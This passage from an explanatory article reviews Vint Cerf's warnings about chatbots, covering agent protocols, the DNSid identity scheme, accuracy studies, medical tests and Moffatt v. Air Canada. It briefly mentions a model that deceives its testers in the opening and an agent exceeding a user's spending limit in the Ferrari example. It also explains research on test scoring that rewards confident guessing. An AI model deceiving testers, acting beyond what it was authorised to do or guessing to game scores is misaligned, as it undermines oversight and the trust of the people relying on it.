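Cerf's own story about the Python program offers a good argument for those extra duties. If a model's makers can't foresee what it will do, nobody can list all its uses. A clinic that offers patients a chatbot probably can't inspect the underlying model, so a rule aimed at uses may put the burden on the party that understands the risk least. Cerf could reply that the clinic would demand guarantees from the developer before signing a contract. Guarantees might work for bad advice, but it is harder to see them working for a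 model that deceives its testers, because that fault exists before anyone puts the model to use. His 2026 remarks about lying models are therefore in tension with his 2024 position.

### Why agents need a precise language

Cerf told Pickard that he was "terrified" by AI agents, which take actions for a user, such as buying or booking, as well as answering. He imagined telling one that he needed transportation, only for it to buy a Ferrari he couldn't afford. A person using a chatbot reads the output and may notice a mistake before it has any effect, but an agent can act on the mistake first.

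His interest in the subject began with a narrower question about interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to work together through shared standards. In a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, prompted by a chance meeting with an official at America's standards institute, he asked how AI systems should exchange information. The internet's basic protocols deliver data reliably but leave the programs at each end to interpret it, so he wondered whether AI systems would also need an agreed vocabulary and grammar. He leaned towards a text-based format that people could read when something went wrong and designers could extend later. As usual, he called himself a non-expert and asked better-qualified readers for ideas.

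Cerf had raised this as a question in 2024, but in the January 2025 essay he predicted that standards for "interbot" exchanges "will be necessary". Constellation Research's *The Human Edge in an Age of Agentic AI* (2026) reports his argument that agents need precise languages to define a requested action and confirm which actions they have completed.

For example, a traveller's agent might write to a hotel's agent, "Hold 20 rooms until Friday." The traveller's agent means the end of Friday, but the hotel's agent releases the rooms on Friday morning. Both readings are normal English. A formal message would have separate fields for the action, the number of rooms and the exact time the hold expires, so the two agents could disagree about the deadline only if one of them broke the standard. The risk of error also grows with the number of handovers between agents. If each handover has an independent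 1% risk of misreading, a chain of 50 has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of at least one error, or about 39%.

Formal languages can express only what their designers provided for, whereas people like LLMs largely because they can ask for anything in their own words. Somebody still has to translate the traveller's wishes into the fields of the message. Cerf conceded in the 2025 essay that conversations between people and models would keep causing misunderstandings, whatever standards the agents used among themselves. A precise language would at least confine the guesswork to the translation, where the agent can show the traveller the exact order and ask for approval.

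At the Open Frontier conference on 30 June 2026, Cerf again rejected the idea that natural language would be enough for machines to coordinate, and predicted that formal protocols would emerge, according to CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026). The computer scientist Dave Patterson announced at the conference that Cerf was retiring from Google, and Cerf left in July, aged 83. Tomé (2026), in *Vint Cerf on why TCP/IP was never patented*, reports that Cerf has since been working on a project that has little to do with AI. He is helping to start Tolero, a company building software for an internet between planets.

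### Who answers for an agent?

Cerf was arguing for identifiable users well before he applied the idea to AI agents. In 2023 he compared online identity to a car's licence plate, which doesn't tell passers-by who the owner is but lets police find out when they have the authority. In 2024 he told Battelle that online anonymity "is not our friend", though he still thought it was important in some conditions.

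On 15 July 2026, Cerf joined a project to identify AI agents at Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-name registry company Identity Digital (Identity Digital, *Internet Architect Vint Cerf Joins Innovation Labs*, 2026). The project's scheme, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity under an existing domain name, with cryptographic proof (Constantin, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, 2026). The other advisers include David Conrad, a former technology chief of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names (Domain Name Wire, 2026). Cerf helped found ICANN and later chaired it.

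The scheme's identifiers are meant to outlast the agents, because an agent may run for a few seconds while a contract it made may cause trouble months later. Ihsanullah (2026) argues in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* that existing standards cover things like logging in and permissions but lack such an identifier.

Cerf's Ferrari example shows how the pieces could fit together. Suppose a customer uses an agent run by a travel company, the agent orders the car from a dealer's agent, and the customer refuses to pay. The details below are a simplified illustration, not the DNSid specification.

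1. The travel company publishes a public key, a long number, under its domain name, and its agent holds the matching private key. The agent signs the order with the private key. The dealer checks the signature against the public one and learns which company stands behind the agent.
2. Both sides keep an audit trail, a record of what their systems did that a court can check. The travel company's trail includes the customer's instruction, any spending limit, the order and the dealer's confirmation. Each side signs its entries.
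3. When the dispute begins, the court checks the signatures and compares the two trails.
4. The trails help to locate the mistake. Perhaps the customer approved the purchase. Perhaps she set a limit of $500 and the agent exceeded it. Or the agent may have asked for a day's hire, and the dealer's agent recorded a sale.
5. The court orders the responsible person or company to pay.

A signature alone won't stop a company from rewriting its own trail and signing it again. The usual protection is to give every entry a fingerprint calculated from its contents and from the fingerprint before it:

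hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and H is a function for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. Changing one old entry changes every later fingerprint. The company could still recalculate them all, so someone else, such as the dealer, has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. Even then, the trail contains only what the company chose to log, and it may not show why the model chose a Ferrari.

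The law also does not settle the fourth step. If the travel company took every reasonable precaution and the error came from a model that it rents from another firm, the trail can establish this without showing whether the travel company, the developer or the customer should bear the loss. Cerf has not claimed to know. He told Pickard that agents raise "all kinds of questions about liability and insurance", and in 2024 he had likened the problem to deciding who pays when a self-driving car hits something. InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a video interview, reports his firmest position, which is that nobody can shift the blame onto software and that a person or a company must always answer for it, though this does not determine which one.

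Identification also does little against a swindler who registers an agent through a company with no money, or who doesn't register at all. It would help more if honest businesses refused to deal with unidentified agents, but that requires a standard that most of them use. DNSid has not reached that point. Ihsanullah, who works for Identity Digital, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, as an individual draft. Anyone may submit one, and it carries no endorsement. DNSid also has a competitor, the Agent Name Service, a separate open standard that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June. It would let people check an agent's permissions and whether anyone has altered its code, as well as whom it represents. Identity Digital also stands to gain commercially if agents come to depend on domain names.

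## Did the warning prove right?

Cerf's warning mixed factual claims with advice, which need to be judged differently. He said that chatbots misstate facts, that reliable ones were a long way off, and that for now their best use was writing fiction. Evidence can support or undermine each claim, although "a long way off" is hard to test because he gave no date. He also advised people not to sell or fund chatbots merely because they were popular. Revenue alone doesn't refute that advice, because companies can make money while ignoring good advice.

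### Questions with changing answers

In October 2026, more than three and a half years after the talk, chatbots still got simple public facts wrong. The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for a nonprofit group. About 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

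Accuracy varied widely between products. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Cerf had talked about chatbots as a class, but with gaps this large a buyer learns little from the average and has to test the specific product.

In a larger test a year earlier, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini. The European Broadcasting Union's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, a count that includes problems other than false information. The figure closest to Cerf's complaint is the 20% with major accuracy problems,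 which included invented details and outdated information. Another 31%, partly overlapping, had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. Chatbots can now supply the provenance that Cerf found missing in 2023, but it can be wrong.

The graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for the public's attention, and the EBU was using the results to press regulators for action. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* notes that they tested only the free versions. Paying customers may have received better answers. In a BBC study that February, more than half of the answers had significant issues, according to DW. Gemini's accuracy improved most between the two studies, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement,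 Gizmodo reported.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented old facts as current, or gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The second mistake resembles what Cerf described with his salad shooter, because it attaches a real rule to the wrong place.

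### Why the errors persist

Cerf blamed false answers on the way chatbots produce text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, supports his most surprising point by proving that a model trained only on true statements should still be expected to make some kinds of error. But Kalai and colleagues don't blame next-word prediction, remarking that people also produce words one at a time. Their proof covers any program that learns to imitate a body of text.

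The proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model makes a bad judge, it must also write falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and E is the number of plausible false ones. The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and is usually small after the first stage of training.

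For a birthday that the training text never mentions, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so V is 1 and E is 364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold for "valid", which is 1/E, or 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misjudgement rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%.

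The paper's result is useful for estimating errors across many facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. This fits Cerf's experience less well, because his biography appears all over the web, though the paper also allows for errors that come from a poor model rather than from scarce facts.

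A model can avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could teach it when to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* on average, which is more than a blank scores. If a test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the average would be *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and guessing would score better than a blank only when *p* was above 1/2. They recommend changing how the main tests score uncertainty. They also asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

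OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests the whole industry uses. Still, the argument about scoring is sound, and it means the people who choose what to reward are partly responsible.

### Medical advice

Cerf gave medicine as his example of a use where mistakes could hurt people. Chatbots have improved quickly at answering written medical questions. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted errors in answers about stroke care. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 produced two hallucinations and its o3 model produced nine. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, two Claude models and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 made none of the errors the test counted, including hallucinations, though some other models still made critical mistakes.

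In another test, in late May 2026, five public chatbots answered questions about vascular surgery, and 107 of the 110 answers received the top score for agreement with medical guidelines. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* warns that when nearly every answer gets full marks, the scale can't show which are safe enough to act on. The answers were also hard to read and hard to verify.

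A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM, and people in the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. Participants read an invented medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

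When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the group without the models. The chatbots made no significant difference to people's decisions about what to do.

The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people didn't include it in their final answer. The advice itself was also sometimes inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

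Most of this failure came from people asking incomplete questions and not using good suggestions, rather than from the eloquent falsehoods Cerf worried about, so a lower hallucination rate would not fix it. The experiment used older models, including GPT-4o, and the participants were not ill. Newer models that ask better follow-up questions might do better with real patients.

Evidence on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's newer service for medical questions, is mixed. In a 2026 test that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, the service recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of such tests accounts for part of the failure rate. Any real failures could affect many people. In a poll that *CARE-Bench* also cites,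 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small-claims case in Canada shows what a chatbot's false answer can cost a business. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to look up reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets totalling 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims after travel. On 8 February 2023, five days before Cerf's talk, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

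To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found for Moffatt on every point.

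The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the real policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another, or to check them against each other. Rivers calculated that the tickets should have cost 979.48 dollars and awarded the difference between that and the price paid, which was 650.88 dollars. Interest and fees raised the total to 812.02 dollars.

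Cerf hoped that provenance would make chatbots safer. The ruling on the link matters to that hope because Air Canada could not use the link to make the customer responsible for checking the chatbot's answer.

The case is weaker evidence about LLMs. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so an employee may have written the incorrect answer. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind higher courts, and 812 dollars is a small sum for an airline. But the same principle would apply to an LLM. The analyst Mark Vena had told TechNewsWorld in the week of Cerf's talk that businesses using AI needed to think about liability for what it produced.

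### Fiction, code and proofs

Cerf said that fiction was the best application "right now", so later progress doesn't make him wrong. But the claim was doubtful even in February 2023, because Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had been selling an LLM-based programming assistant since the previous summer.

The remark has proved a poor guide to where the technology was heading. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI has also affected ordinary companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026, in which 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some piece of software because they could build it themselves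 with AI coding tools.

A machine that only chopped up and tossed existing sentences would almost never produce a valid proof that nobody had written before. The salad shooter comparison therefore describes these systems' abilities poorly, though it still fits some of their mistakes. Cerf also doubted that AI could form abstract concepts, and that doubt now looks weak. His related point, that machines need far more examples than a child does, holds up better, because the models train on far more text than any child hears.

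The same technology can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and also give voters the wrong deadline, probably in part because a computer can run code, and often check a proof, automatically. Developers can then reward correct results in training, and users can discard failed attempts, without waiting for human raters, whose feedback Cerf thought was too scarce. A program can't calculate when voter registration closes in Michigan, so it has to find the right page and check whether it is out of date.

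### What happened to the money

Cerf's advice would look sound if investors who backed chatbots for their popularity had done worse than those who first checked that the products worked, but not if popularity had turned out to be a reliable guide to useful products. The evidence is indirect because revenue figures don't show why people invested.

OpenAI is the strongest case against caution. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion, over half of it from businesses. Press reports in January 2023 valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. By October 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI annualised revenues $20B less than previously signalled* (2026), an AI-written digest of a CNBC story. Anyone who avoided OpenAI because of Cerf's warning missed a very large gain, at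 least on paper.

OpenAI's valuation reflects earnings that investors expect but the company has yet to make. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. The article also reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Unverified figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) put the company's cash spending in 2026 at $45 billion more than it takes in.

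Other companies did much worse. In February 2023, a spokesman for the AI search company Neeva told TechNewsWorld that AI was the most exciting technology since the iPhone. Within months, Neeva closed its search engine and sold itself to the data company Snowflake. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

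OpenAI's success can't settle whether the warning was right, because the return from buying popular chatbot companies also depends on how many failures an investor bought. Suppose an investor had put equal sums into 20 such companies in early 2023, and one had grown 29-fold, as OpenAI's valuation did, while the rest had become worthless. The investor would have 29/20, or 1.45 times the original money. With 40 companies, it would be 0.73 times, a loss. New shares issued along the way would lower both figures.

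The ethical part of Cerf's advice is a separate question, because a large profit does not make it honest to sell a product that the seller knows to be unreliable. The answer depends on whether the seller told customers how often the product failed.

### Hennessy and the analysts

The analysts who predicted that companies would put commercial interests ahead of caution were right, and Google is the best example. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told the same conference that Google had hesitated to release a chatbot because such systems could give wrong or toxic answers, SiliconANGLE reported. That same day, Prakash (2023) wrote in *Tech leaders from Google search boss Prabhakar Raghavan* that Bard would open to the public within weeks. Google opened it in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. Greg Sterling had told TechNewsWorld that the largest companies talked about responsible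 AI but were "forging ahead regardless".

Hennessy agreed with Cerf about the chatbots' faults. In Celesta Capital's *Tech Trend Outlook* (2023), an edited transcript, he says that ChatGPT is always confident, even when wrong, and that the technology is not yet a product. But he expected useful business applications within a year or two, according to SiliconANGLE, and saw generative AI as an "amplifier" of human ability, giving people a draft to improve.

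Hennessy's forecast has held up better than Cerf's remark about fiction. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up chatbots across the business, a higher share than for any other AI tool, and 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. The survey took place more than a year after the two years Hennessy predicted had passed, so it supports the substance of his forecast but doesn't confirm his timing.

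The same survey also partly supports Cerf's warning. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, although more organisations were using it widely. The question covered every kind of AI, so the share crediting chatbots alone can't be higher. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. These figures are respondents' own estimates. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

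Hennessy's idea of an amplifier fits this pattern, since a person can finish a report sooner without the company earning more from it. He was less successful in predicting what form the products would take. He expected developers to build systems for particular tasks "rather than try to build one system that does everything", but the general-purpose chatbot became the most widely used tool.
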